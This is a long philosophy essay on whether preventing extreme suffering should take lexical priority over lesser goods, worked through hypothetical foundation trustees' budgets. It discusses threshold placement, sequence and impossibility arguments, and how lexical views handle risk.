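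His view sets one threshold for important goods and bads and another for trivial ones. Suppose the trustees set them at 100 hours of agony and 10,000 headaches. A plan that prevents over 100 more hours of agony than another is better, however many headaches the other would relieve. For smaller differences, the thresholds give an exchange rate of one hour of agony to 100 headaches, so preventing 10 hours of agony is better than relieving 900 headaches. Preventing 10 hours of agony is neither better nor worse than relieving 2,000 headaches, and the two are not equally good. Relieving headaches is never better than preventing agony, whatever the numbers.

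Nebel compares this to two Beatles albums. Someone may think that neither *Revolver* nor *Rubber Soul* is better, and still think so after imagining one more great song on *Revolver*. If the albums had been exactly equal, the extra song would have made *Revolver* better.

The sequence argument needs completeness to get from "a pain is not lexically worse than the next milder one" to "enough of the milder pain is at least as bad". Without completeness, no pain in the sequence has to be lexically worse than the next, so the trustees could relieve a billion people at 79 instead of one person at 80 without doing anything wrong.

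But Nebel concedes that, at some point in the sequence, no number of people with the milder pain could be worse than one person with the more severe pain, a relation he calls strong noninferiority. The trustees would be allowed to help the billion people at 79, but doing so would not be better than helping the one person. This is less extreme than requiring them to help the one person, though a lot still depends on a slight difference in pain.

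Nebel explains the remaining break by vagueness. It is vague when a pain becomes agony, just as it is vague when a man losing his hair becomes bald. Someone could seem to prove that nobody is bald by repeating "one hair makes no difference", and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with that proof. Nebel expects that whatever solves that puzzle will also answer the sequence argument. He adds that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem. They think lives worth living are good and lives not worth living are bad, so in a long enough sequence of lives, a nanosecond of mild pleasure must separate the last good life from the first bad one.

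That comparison helps Nebel less than it may seem. Putting the utilitarian's line in slightly the wrong place does little harm, because lives just above and just below it are both worth almost nothing. With a slightly misplaced lexical line, the trustees might pass over a million people in terrible pain. Nebel's reply also depends on incommensurable values, and he now seriously doubts whether they are possible.

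### Degrees of truth

In many-valued logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, rather than only true or false as in ordinary logic, so "he is bald" can become slightly truer with each hair a man loses. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, investigates whether sequence arguments still work in such a logic. He grants completeness and transitivity for the sake of argument and does not rely on vagueness.

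The answer depends on what transitivity means when each step is only partly true. Suppose a sequence has 100 steps, and at each step the claim that enough of the milder pain is at least as bad as the more severe pain is true to degree 0.99.

- If the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true step, it is true to at least 0.99.
- If it must be at least as true as the product of the steps, it is true to at least 0.37.
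- If each step may take away 0.01, the conclusion can be completely false.

Knutsson proves that, under the first two rules, torture can be lexically worse than a mild ache to degree 1 only if some pain is lexically worse than its neighbour to degree 1. This does not follow under the subtraction rule. Under the product rule, a defender can also say that torture is lexically worse to some high degree short of 1, without having to accept that any pain is lexically worse than its neighbour to that degree. Knutsson tentatively concludes that most of the rules that make the argument valid are intuitively problematic, but leaves a full defence of this view to later work.

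Vinding proposes a simple model that fits the subtracting rule. Each state of suffering is lexically worse than the next to degree 0.01, and the degrees add up, so the first state is fully lexically worse than the hundredth state after it. This is the most gradual of the proposed answers, because no single step makes much difference.

It is less clear how the trustees should act on degrees of truth. Suppose that "one person at 60 is worse off than any number at 50 could make up for" is true to degree 0.1, and they have to fund either the one person or the million people at 50. If they follow lexical priority whenever its degree of truth is over 0.5, their budget will still have a sharp threshold. To avoid one, they would need a rule that changes allocations gradually with the degree of truth, but Knutsson leaves open what the degrees mean.

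### Giving up transitivity

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin draw a more radical conclusion from such sequences. They accept that each step makes things worse and that mild aches are still not worse than torture, so they doubt that "better than" is transitive.

This lets the trustees keep all their judgements about pairs of outcomes, but the judgements form a circle. Suppose they start with 10⁹⁹ mild aches and can pay $1 to move to the next outcome, in which a tenth as many people are in slightly worse pain. They think each move is an improvement, so they make 99 of them and arrive at one person being tortured. They think this is worse than the mild aches, so they pay another dollar to go back. They have spent $100 and are where they started. If all 100 outcomes are available at once, each has a better alternative, so the trustees can't choose the best one.

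Nebel and Klocksiem both keep transitivity, and Mogensen could not take its denial seriously. Giving up transitivity may not end the problem, since Knutsson notes that other philosophers have built sequence arguments that don't assume it.

### High or low

Even if some threshold is defensible, the trustees still have to decide where to put it, and critics argue that both high and low thresholds have unacceptable results. If the threshold is high, such as the worst torture anyone has endured, vast amounts of suffering just below it are preferable to a little above it. The woman who had to fill a trillion lives with near-agony to shorten her torture by an hour faced this problem.

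With a low threshold, such as the pain of a broken hip, the suffering just below the line is less terrible, but happiness can make up for very little. A world of a billion flourishing people, one of whom breaks a hip, would be worse than an empty world. The view then differs little from the lexical form of negative utilitarianism, on which no happiness can make up for a pinprick, and the threshold was meant to avoid that result.

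A threshold in the middle has both problems in a milder form. This position is consistent, and someone might accept it as the least bad option. But what the suffering is like should explain why the threshold lies where it does, and it would be suspicious if the right place happened to be wherever the two problems balanced.

Some defenders soften the high threshold by making the happiness needed to offset suffering rise without limit as severity approaches the line. Suppose the line is 10 and offsetting an hour at severity *s* takes 1/(10 − *s*) units of happiness. Then an hour at 9 takes 1 unit, an hour at 9.9 takes 10, and an hour at 9.99 takes 100, while no amount can offset an hour at 10. This removes the sudden jump in how much happiness is required. But a finite amount of happiness can still offset any number of hours at 9.99, so no number of them can be as bad as one hour at 10, and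 the woman's choice is unchanged. The formula also implies that some pain short of the line, such as a very bad headache, would need an astronomical amount of happiness to offset it, which people who doubted the threshold are unlikely to find easier to believe.

If the trustees don't know where the line is, they could also assign a probability to each place it might be. They would then have to decide how to treat a small chance that a given pain is above the line, which is a difficulty for lexical views in general.

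### What rival views must accept

Lexical views can still be the best available if their rivals imply something worse. Vinding thinks many people would find a lexical ranking easier to accept than the claim that enough mild discomfort could be worse than a day of intense suffering. The comparison extends to population ethics, where critics of lexical views argue that every plausible theory leads to some repugnant result.

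| View | What it must accept |
|---|---|
| Happiness can offset any suffering, with no lexical ranking | Many lives of torture, plus enough lives barely worth living, are better than a large population with excellent lives |
| Only suffering counts, with no lexical ranking | Adding many lives of torture is an improvement if it slightly eases the pain of enough other people |
| Only suffering counts, and extreme suffering comes first | Adding any amount of suffering just below the threshold is an improvement if it prevents a little above it |
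| Higher goods and extreme suffering both outrank lesser things, and enough higher goods can offset extreme suffering | Adding many lives of torture is an improvement if enough other people each gain a small amount of a higher good |

Defenders of views on which only suffering counts argue that these views have the least repugnant implications. They accept one person's suffering only to prevent other suffering, never to give someone else more pleasure. Views that let happiness offset suffering must also prefer some populations in which every life includes torture, as long as enough bliss follows it. The lexical version of the suffering-only view has the further advantage of never trading torture for a trivial improvement.

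Many people find it repugnant that, on these views, nothing is lost when a large population of happy people never exists, and this comparison leaves that out. Those who made the comparison and their sympathisers argue that other factors confuse people's intuitions about non-existence. Someone who thinks that happy lives are good in themselves will not accept this and will rate the views differently.

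Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it lets happiness offset any suffering below the threshold. It rejects many lives of torture in exchange for lives barely worth living, but if the threshold is high, it can accept many lives of near-torture instead. With a lower threshold, the lives it accepts are less terrible, but a broken hip can then outweigh a flourishing world.

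### How much falls under the first priority

Moving the threshold changes the size of the foundation's priority pile. Suppose the trustees count everyone whose pain reaches a given score, and relieving all of them for a year would cost these hypothetical sums.

| Threshold | People above it | Cost ($ million) | Left from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 300 | 10 | 90 |
| 9 or more | 4,000 | 60 | 40 |
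| 7 or more | 50,000 | 400 | 0 |

With a threshold of 9, the trustees have money left for the theatre. Lowering it to 7 would make the priority pile need four times the whole budget, so the theatre would close, even though nobody's view of the arts or of the worst pain had changed. The criterion also matters. If the trustees asked about consent, only some of the people at 7 would belong in the pile, and the trustees could take some of those people out of it by making their pain easier to bear.

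Lowering the threshold can also hurt the people in the worst pain. Relieving the 300 people at 10 costs about $33,000 each, while relieving the 46,000 whose pain is at least 7 but below 9 costs about $7,400 each. With a threshold of 7, trustees who count everyone at or above it equally and want to help as many people as possible would spend the entire $100 million on the cheaper cases, and the 300 would get nothing. A trustee who lowered the threshold out of concern for suffering would probably not want this. She could add a second threshold at 10, as Vinding's idea of several thresholds would allow, so that the 300 came first, but she would then have to defend both thresholds against the sequence argument.

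## Why an insatiable first priority leaves later ones unused

Once the trustees have settled on a severity threshold, they know which applications to read first, but they will reach the others only if the first pile can run out. Rawls saw this problem when he proposed a lexical order for principles of justice. He wrote that later principles will never come into play unless the earlier ones "have but a limited application" and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. If the principle of utility came first, he added, "it would render otiose all subsequent criteria", meaning that they would serve no purpose.

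A society can always produce a little more satisfaction, so one that put utility first would never move on to equality. Rawls instead gave priority to equal liberty, which can be satisfied. A legislature can, for example, give every adult the vote and then turn to something else.

Rawls's own wording leaves it unclear whether his first principle can ever be fully satisfied. In the final version, which Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) reproduces, each person has an equal right to "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone can share. If this refers only to the liberties the law grants, a country can satisfy it with a good constitution. If it also covers how well the state protects those liberties, the state could always do more, such as staffing another court, and the principle about economic inequality might never take effect. Rawls's order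 works only on something like the first reading. He also conceded that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, though it might be a useful approximation under special conditions.

### A budget of $500 million

Suppose the trustees save up five years' income and have $500 million to spend. Without their help, the people in their region will endure a total of 1,000 years of extreme suffering. After the trustees have spent *x* million dollars on preventing it, the number of years that remain is

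1000e^(−*x*/50).

| Spent ($ million) | Years of extreme suffering left | Prevented by the latest million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 20 years |
| 100 | 135 | 2.7 years |
| 250 | 6.7 | 50 days |
| 500 | 0.05 | 8 hours |

The 500th million dollars spent on preventing suffering averts less than a thousandth of a year of it. A lexical rule still spends the money that way, so schools and the arts get nothing, though in the earlier model $23 million would have brought them to 90% of their greatest possible value. Taking that sum from the suffering budget would have allowed about ten more days of agony, after the trustees had already prevented nearly all of the 1,000 years.

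Some people may think that preventing eight hours of unbearable pain is worth $1 million. Under the lexical rule, preventing eight seconds of it would also be worth $1 million, and eight seconds is all that the last million would prevent if the budget were a little over $900 million.

Suppose instead that $40 million would end all the extreme suffering in the region. The trustees would spend the $40 million and have $460 million left for their later priorities. Suffering has the same lexical priority in both cases, so whether the theatre gets any money depends on whether the trustees can finish the first task.

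A trustee might instead give suffering an enormous but finite weight, so that a year of agony mattered as much as a million points of value from schools and the arts. With $500 million, she would still spend everything on reducing suffering and leave the theatre with nothing. But she would start to fund the arts once the budget passed about $725 million, whereas a trustee who followed the lexical rule never would.

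### Waiting for a tie

Under a lexical order, schools and the arts can affect the choice only between plans that are exactly equal on extreme suffering.

Such ties are common when a goal can be completed. If $40 million ends the suffering, plans that spend $40 million and $60 million on it both leave none, so the trustees can choose between them by comparing what each does for the schools. On the exponential curve, plans that spend different amounts on suffering never tie.

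Even plans that spend the same amount on suffering are unlikely to reduce it by exactly the same amount. Suppose a donor gives the trustees $1 million that they may spend only on a school or a theatre. One of the school's pupils might become a nurse and relieve suffering, while the theatre might lead a few more people to drive on an icy road and risk a crash. If the two buildings' effects on suffering differ at all, that difference decides the choice, and the trustees never need to ask which building would otherwise be better for the town.

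One critic of lexical views applies the argument to a person choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. If preventing extreme suffering comes first, the person should work out which flavour is likely to lead to less of it, and may consider taste only if the expected amounts are exactly equal. The critic concludes that, on such a view, people should almost never think about how happy their choices would make them.

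A defender of lexical priority could reply that someone choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream can treat them as equal if she has no idea which causes more suffering. That is reasonable if she has no evidence at all, but if she had once read that vanilla pickers have more accidents than cocoa farmers, she would have to choose chocolate, however much she preferred vanilla. Under the lexical rule, she should at least not research ice cream for long, because she could spend the time preventing suffering.

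Nebel calls the standard lexical order implausibly extreme, and on his own view later priorities can count without an exact tie on the first. Under the earlier threshold of 100 hours of agony, the trustees could permissibly move up to about $11 million of their $500 million to schools if the schools gained enough from it. Moving more would push the extra suffering past 100 hours. Nebel thinks it more plausible that people may sacrifice any amount of trivial goods for the most important ones than that they must.

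### Is "enough" too much?

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about people who have too little. Most sufficientarians think that giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, takes lexical priority over other aims in distributing goods. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, calls this priority excessive and gives four cases in which he thinks it leads to the wrong choice. In each case, 100 units of advantage is enough, and sufficientarians must prefer the second outcome because it brings more people up to 100.

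| What the priority overrides | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the benefits | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| The number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |
| Fairness among people who have enough | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One at 300, two at 100 |

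Knight points out that the ten people in the second case could just as well be billions. In the third case, the workers and the idlers have the same abilities, and the idlers deserve 90. He argues that anyone who rejects the second outcome in even one case should give up the lexical priority.

Roger Crisp, a sufficientarian, gives absolute priority only to non-trivial benefits, which might exclude the single unit in these cases. Knight answers that the difference between trivial and non-trivial benefits can be tiny. A minute increase in a benefit's size would then take it from hardly counting to outweighing any gain to people who have enough. The trustees would face the same problem if they decided that preventing eight hours of agony was worth the last million but preventing eight seconds was not.

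Some of Knight's cases count more than others against priority for extreme suffering. The third loses most of its force, because someone at 99 may be nearly content, whereas someone just past the severity threshold is in unbearable pain, and few people think that idlers deserve agony. The first two apply directly to the five hundredth million, which buys eight hours of relief however many children go without schooling as a result. The fourth shows that a lexical order can also exclude principles of fairness. If one plan prevented a minute more agony than another, the trustees would have to choose it even if it put every new school in the richest town.

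Knight suggests that sufficientarians should treat bringing people up to the threshold as one important aim among several, and weigh it against the total benefit, the position of the worse off and people's responsibility for how they fare. This would let the trustees fund a school. But they would need to choose a weight, and a very large one changes little. Suppose each unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. In Knight's first case, the outcome with people at 200 and 99 scores 100 + 199 × 101 = 20,199, and the outcome with both at 100 scores 200 × 101 = 20,200. The one unit below the threshold still outweighs the 100 units above it, and would be outweighed only if the weight were below 100.

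Knight admits that the lexical version is attractive in that nobody has to justify a weight. On his alternative, people would have to defend a threshold, a rule for how much priority the worse off receive, and the threshold's importance relative to that rule.

### Many small gains

If the trustees give up lexical priority, very small benefits to enough people might outweigh one person's agony. Crisp and Huseby both object to weighted views for this reason. In Thomas Scanlon's well-known example, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup for millions of viewers. Most people think he should be rescued anyway.

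Knight agrees about the man, but responds with a case in which an airport could either repair a shabby terminal or build a new one. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings. Building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries, while the repairs would cause none. Knight thinks it is permissible to build the new terminal. He suspects that the transmitter case misleads people because they can picture the man, while the viewers are an anonymous crowd.

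The comparison is not quite fair, because the builders chose dangerous work and the man in the transmitter room did not choose the shocks. Knight replies that sufficientarians cannot appeal to this difference, since they want to lift people to the threshold even when those people are responsible for being below it. But someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering could still think consent matters.

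It would be convenient to have a rule between the two extremes, under which small benefits could never add up to outweigh a large claim, but large enough benefits to other people could outweigh a small gain to the worst off. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, show how hard it is to find one. They prove that no ranking of outcomes meets all four of these conditions:

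- Priority for the worst off: when the worst off are poor enough and the best off rich enough, any gain to one of the worst off justifies some small loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are.
- Some adding up: in a large enough population, it is an improvement if one person loses very little and everyone else gains a great deal.
- No circles: if a chain of improvements leads from one outcome to another, the first is not better than the last.
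- Replication: multiplying every group in two outcomes by the same number does not change which outcome is better.

In their illustration, 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. A gain of at least 2 to a poor person is assumed to justify a loss of 1 to each rich person. The first step raises one poor person to 3 and lowers every rich person to 199, which is an improvement. The second does the same for another poor person, lowering the rich to 198. After 100 such improvements, the poor are all at 3 and the rich are all at 100.

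Another case is a group of five, with one person at 3 and four at 100. Under the condition about adding up, it would be an improvement if the first person lost 3 and the others gained 100 each. By replication, making the same change in a hundred such groups at once would also be an improvement. But the hundred groups contain 500 people, and the change puts all of them back where they started, so the ranking is circular.

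As in the sequence argument about pain, small steps that each look right lead to a result that looks wrong. Here, 400 people have each lost 100 units so that 100 people could each gain 3.

Any of the conditions can be dropped, but doing so creates other problems. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel proposed ranking two outcomes by comparing the strongest complaint anyone has against each, but this method can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Another rule doubles the weight at each step down from the best off to the worst off. It ranks an outcome with two people at levels 3 and 10 above one with both at 5, but reverses that ranking when there are twice as many people at each level.

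The third option is very close to the trustees' own ranking. It sets a poverty line, first minimises people's total shortfall below it, and uses gains above the line only to break ties. Because it adds up benefits among the poor, a large gain to several poor people can outweigh a small loss to another. But even an insignificant gain to someone below the line outweighs reducing everyone else from great comfort to exactly the line, which is the kind of result Knight finds excessive.

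Fleurbaey and his co-authors also consider weakening the priority condition and asking which acts are permissible instead of which outcomes are better. On the most promising version, each person's complaint depends on the best she could have had under any available option. An option can then become impermissible because another option, which nobody was going to choose, is no longer available. Two of the three think a sound theory cannot allow this, and the third disagrees. They do not endorse any of the solutions they consider.

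So a trustee who rejects lexical priority because it closes the theatre will probably have to accept that enough small benefits to comfortable people can outweigh a large benefit to someone in misery. The proof covers only benefits to individuals, so it does not directly apply to a pluralist who thinks a play has value apart from its audience. But given the proof, sufficientarians and defenders of priority for agony can fairly ask their critics what they would replace lexical priority with.

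### Vinding's reply

Michael Huemer objected that giving lexical priority to extreme suffering would put all resources into a narrow range of projects aimed directly at it. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, argues that this priority is less restrictive in practice than it looks.

Vinding first answers that giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering does not imply giving it priority over everything else. Someone could rank rights violations or premature deaths as highly as extreme suffering, or accept duties that limit what people may do to reduce it. This adds goals to the first rank but doesn't help those below it. If the trustees also gave first priority to preventing premature deaths, the theatre would come after two endless goals.

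His second answer accepts for the sake of argument that reducing extreme suffering is the only goal. The next dollar may be best spent on one of a few projects, but if humanity moved vast resources into today's best causes, others would become more promising. To reduce suffering well, humanity as a whole needs good political institutions, better cooperation between people, and research in fields from mathematics to sociology. Even someone who will work on a single cause should usually explore several before choosing one, and will need many skills to work on it competently.

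The $500 million budget supports Vinding here. Suppose that plays relieve some people's despair. If the trustees had $100 million, they would fund a theatre only if it prevented more than 2.7 years of extreme suffering per million dollars. If they had $500 million, it would need to prevent only a little over eight hours per million. As the best opportunities run out, projects with small and indirect effects start to qualify, so a richer foundation with one insatiable goal could fund a wider variety of projects than a poorer one. But each project would still have to qualify by reducing extreme suffering, and the trustees would choose the play that relieved the most despair, regardless of its artistic merit.

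Critics also say that a lexical view would ignore mild suffering. Vinding replies that reducing mild suffering still has value when other things are equal. He grants, for the sake of argument, that other things are virtually never equal, but thinks that people who ignore mild suffering may learn to ignore worse suffering too.

His main reply is that nobody can tell from the outside exactly who is suffering extremely. Severe depression may not look very bad, and a patient who wakes in terrible pain during surgery may appear unconscious. The uncertainty is greater for fish and insects. Some of the people asking the foundation for help with sore knees may therefore be in unbearable pain.

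He imagines a choice between helping a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. Someone who rounded these chances to 0 and 100% would help the larger animals. But the expected number capable of such suffering is 100 million among the small animals and 510,000 among the larger ones, so by that measure the small animals should come first. Priorities then change gradually with the probabilities instead of switching abruptly at 50%.

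This reply gives the trustees a reason to fund the knee clinic, but only because some of its patients may be in agony. If the trustees could reliably test for unbearable pain, the patients who had it would get first priority, and the rest would again matter only when options tied on that priority. The reply gives even less support to funding the theatre, since a poorly attended play doesn't involve hidden agony.

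### What instrumental value protects

Some defenders of suffering-focused views go further than Vinding, and argue that these views need not give other good things any less weight in practice than rival theories do. They point to the many ways in which such things help to reduce suffering:

- Rest and enjoyment prevent burnout, which can take years to recover from.
- Friendship and community prevent much suffering directly, and people whose own needs are met find it easier to care about others.
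- Knowledge helps people find out what works, and they often learn useful skills through play or curiosity before they know what the skills are for.
- Cooperation between people with different values avoids conflicts that could cause far more suffering.
- Respect for autonomy protects people from rulers who claim to know better.

The case for rest is especially strong, because even a foundation that cared only about agony should insist that its doctors take holidays. A doctor who treats dying patients every week of the year might burn out after five years, having worked 260 weeks. If she takes six weeks off each year and lasts thirty years, she works 1,380 weeks.

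She may also rest better if she doesn't treat each holiday as a means to an end. Those who make this argument warn that thinking of friends or hobbies as "merely instrumental" can be counterproductive. So someone with a single ultimate goal could sincerely follow a rule like "enjoy your evenings and don't calculate", and her life might look much like anyone else's.

But the argument justifies only as much of a good thing as the first goal needs. If a seventh week off would not lengthen the doctor's career or improve her work, she should spend that week with her patients, however much she would enjoy the time off. When she retires, she will still need enough company and comfort to keep her from despair, but her holidays will no longer help patients. Spending money to give her a wonderful old age would then be justified only if it reduced extreme suffering more than the same money could elsewhere.

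The protection also depends on facts that could change. If a pill prevented burnout without side effects, the case for most of the doctor's holidays would disappear, even though they would be just as enjoyable. Autonomy is somewhat safer, because people who make exceptions to it have so often abused them that a firm rule probably prevents more suffering. Someone who thinks people have a right to run their own lives will still find this a strange reason to respect autonomy, since a ruler who really did know better would have no reason to hold back.

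If something is valuable only because it helps reduce suffering, it is easier to justify in a person's own life than in a budget. People who devote themselves to reducing suffering need sleep, friends and some fun, and can't easily find substitutes that take less time or money. A foundation can compare a theatre with every other way of relieving despair, and if a telephone helpline relieves more of it per dollar, the theatre will lose its grant.

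## Lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain

The trustees cannot know in advance how much despair a helpline or a theatre will relieve, so if they give extreme suffering lexical priority, they need a rule for comparing plans whose outcomes are uncertain. The obvious rule is to multiply each possible amount of extreme suffering by its probability, add up the results for each plan and choose the plan with the lowest total, using other considerations only to break ties.

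Suppose a new school would have places for 1,000 children, but building it adds one chance in a billion that someone will suffer a year of agony, perhaps because a delivery van crashes. The expected increase is about a thirtieth of a second of agony. Under this rule, that is enough to reject the school, even if it had a million places. If building the school instead lowered the risk by one in a billion, and no other plan did better, the trustees would have to build it even if the children learned nothing. Nearly every act changes the probability of some extreme suffering, so differences this small would determine nearly every choice.

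The trustees can't avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not fully cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though one of the other two would turn out better. A doctor who puts the risk of death first would also prescribe A. But if A had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the patient, and doing nothing had none, that doctor would have to leave the complaint untreated.

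### Infinite badness

Martin Smith (2025) shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that we cannot express lexical priority by calling a death, or a case of agony, infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. She should obviously choose the safest. But any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so on this view all three medicines are equally bad and she may prescribe any of them.

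Pairs of numbers, like those the trustees use, solve this problem. The doctor compares the probabilities of death first and considers headaches and other minor harms only to break a tie, so she chooses the safest medicine. Smith credits this approach to the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. It still gives a strange answer when someone could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. If the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, the friend must go without painkillers, and so must any number of other friends who could have shared them.

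### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical views have no good way to deal with such chances. He calls a consideration that always wins a "higher reason" and the thing it outranks a "lesser good". His argument runs as follows:

1. On a lexical view, if an act is certain to violate a higher reason, no amount of a lesser good can justify it.
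2. People are hardly ever certain, so the view must also cover acts that have some probability *p* of violating the higher reason.
3. The higher reason could override any amount of the lesser good whenever *p* is above 0, only when *p* is 1, or whenever *p* is above some limit in between.
4. If it does so whenever *p* is above 0, the view is absurdly demanding.
5. If it does so only when *p* is 1, the view almost never applies.
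6. If there is a limit in between, two acts can each be right while doing both is wrong, or each be wrong while doing both is right.

Huemer illustrates this with a view of Parfit's called Perfectionism, on which no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor can give to an art school or to people whose lives are barely worth living. With enough training and money, almost anyone might produce a masterpiece, though for most people the chance is minute. If any chance of a masterpiece is enough to give the school priority, it should get all the money. If certainty is required, the school never has priority, because no grant is certain to produce a masterpiece.

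Now suppose the donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the limit. Each grant on its own would be a mistake, since the money would do more good for the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the limit, so the donor should support both. Huemer objects that two acts that are each wrong don't become right when done together.

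His principles apply to two acts only if each is right, or wrong, whether or not the person also does the other. This excludes, for example, the case of a bomb-disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is right only if she doesn't cut the blue one. The two grants do not interfere with each other in this way.

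The demandingness objection in step 4 is the easiest to resist. It is most damaging to absolute prohibitions. A ban on every act with some chance of breaking a promise would forbid everything, because any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten making. A lexical ranking always leaves the trustees a permissible choice, because at least one of their plans must have the lowest expected suffering. Huemer has shown that the lexical view is extreme, but a trustee who already accepts that preventing eight seconds of agony is worth $1 million probably knew that, and may also accept that one chance in a billion should decide whether to build a school.

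### The skier and the 5% limit

A less extreme trustee might give suffering lexical priority only when its probability is high enough. Jackson and Michael Smith object to such thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their main example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. An absolutist who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but permissible to kill an attacker, must decide how sure she needs to be that the skier is an attacker.

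Suppose a rule lets someone shoot a skier who is threatening ten people as long as the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%. Her evidence puts that chance at 4%, so she may shoot. Now suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people, and their chances of being innocent are independent. She may shoot either of them. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so if she shoots both, the chance that she kills an innocent person is 7.84%. This is above the 5% limit, so the rule forbids shooting both even though it allows each shot when considered separately.

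Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow the trustee to shoot the skier even if the skier meant no harm, so Huemer prefers the example of punishing innocent people. A trustee who ranks outcomes by the number of terrible deaths would also shoot the skier, because one death is better than ten. But if she adopted a limit on acceptable risk, she would have the same problem with combining risks. If two school buildings each carried a 4% risk of causing someone agony, she could approve each one separately but not both together, so whether she may build them could depend on whether the architect submits one plan or two.

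### Judging the whole course of action

The trustees could apply the limit to everything they do instead of to each grant. Patrick Hawley replies to Jackson and Smith in roughly this way, according to *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018). On his view, people first eliminate every act or combination of acts whose risk is above the limit, and then choose among the rest by another rule, such as expected benefit. The trustees could then build either school but not both, so the contradiction disappears.

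The drawback is that small risks soon add up to more than the limit. If each grant has a one in 1,000 chance of causing agony, the trustees can make 51 grants, but a 52nd would push the combined risk above 5% and be forbidden, however much good it would do. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. If every convicted defendant had a one in 20,000 chance of being innocent, a thousandth of the limit, a million convictions would still include about 50 innocent people, so a society that applied the limit to the whole system could hardly punish anyone.

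It is also unclear whose acts count toward the limit. If it covers what everyone does, jurors would need stronger evidence when other juries had already convicted many people. If it covers only a person's own acts, jurors who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure in their next case, while new jurors would need to be only 95% sure. Similarly, the foundation could double its allowance by splitting into two.

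Lee-Stronach adds a case in which the elimination rule leaves a doctor with no permitted option. The doctor must give each of her thirty patients either drug A or drug B. For each patient, there is a 90% chance that A will cure and B will harm, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The chance that A suits all thirty is only about 4%, so if she gives it to everyone, she is about 96% likely to harm somebody. If the limit on that risk is 95%, the rule excludes this option. Giving everyone B is even riskier, and giving B to some patients breaks another of her absolute rules, which forbids using the drug more likely to harm a patient. Yet giving everyone A is plainly her best option.

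### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, also reply to Jackson and Smith. On the view they develop, duties not to harm are owed to individuals, so the limit applies to the risk each person faces. The absolutist may therefore shoot both skiers, because each has a 4% chance of being innocent, which is within the limit. The 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent is not a risk that any individual faces.

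A limit on each person's risk works well when each act puts a different person at risk, but it doesn't limit how many people may suffer. Suppose the limit is 5% and the trustees can choose between two vaccination programmes, both hugely beneficial. One gives a single patient a 5.1% chance of agony. The other gives each of a million patients a 4% chance, so about 40,000 of them will suffer it. The rule forbids the first programme and may allow the second. Huemer gives the example of a soldier who may not shoot one man with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

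Small risks can also add up within one person's life. If a patient has three illnesses and each treatment carries an independent 4% risk of agony, the combined risk is about 11.5%. A rule that limits the risk of agony to 5% would allow each treatment on its own but not all three together.

Lee-Stronach argues that such replies change the content of absolutist theories, but the problem is their structure. He proves that if a theory has a certain absolutist structure, no decision rule for it meets his conditions for adequate guidance, though he thinks few, if any, existing moral theories have this structure. In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, he proves further results about which theories with absolute constraints can handle risk.

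### Ignoring very small risks

The 5% limit allows benefits to outweigh smaller risks. Another rule is to ignore risks completely when they are small enough. Philosophers call such risks *de minimis*. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring them would let absolutist theories give enough guidance when outcomes are uncertain. Ignoring risks below one in 50 million, for example, would let the trustees approve the school, with its one-in-a-billion risk, and let the driver go to the pharmacy.

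The difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. In a version of an example Martin Smith discusses, a friend has a headache and there are 100 million identical pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. Giving the friend a random pill has one chance in 100 million of killing them, which is below the limit. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance is one in 10 million, which is above it. But someone could treat each poisoned pill as a separate risk of one in 100 million and ignore all ten. If she treated every pill as a separate possibility, she would ignore everything that could happen, including the headache going away.

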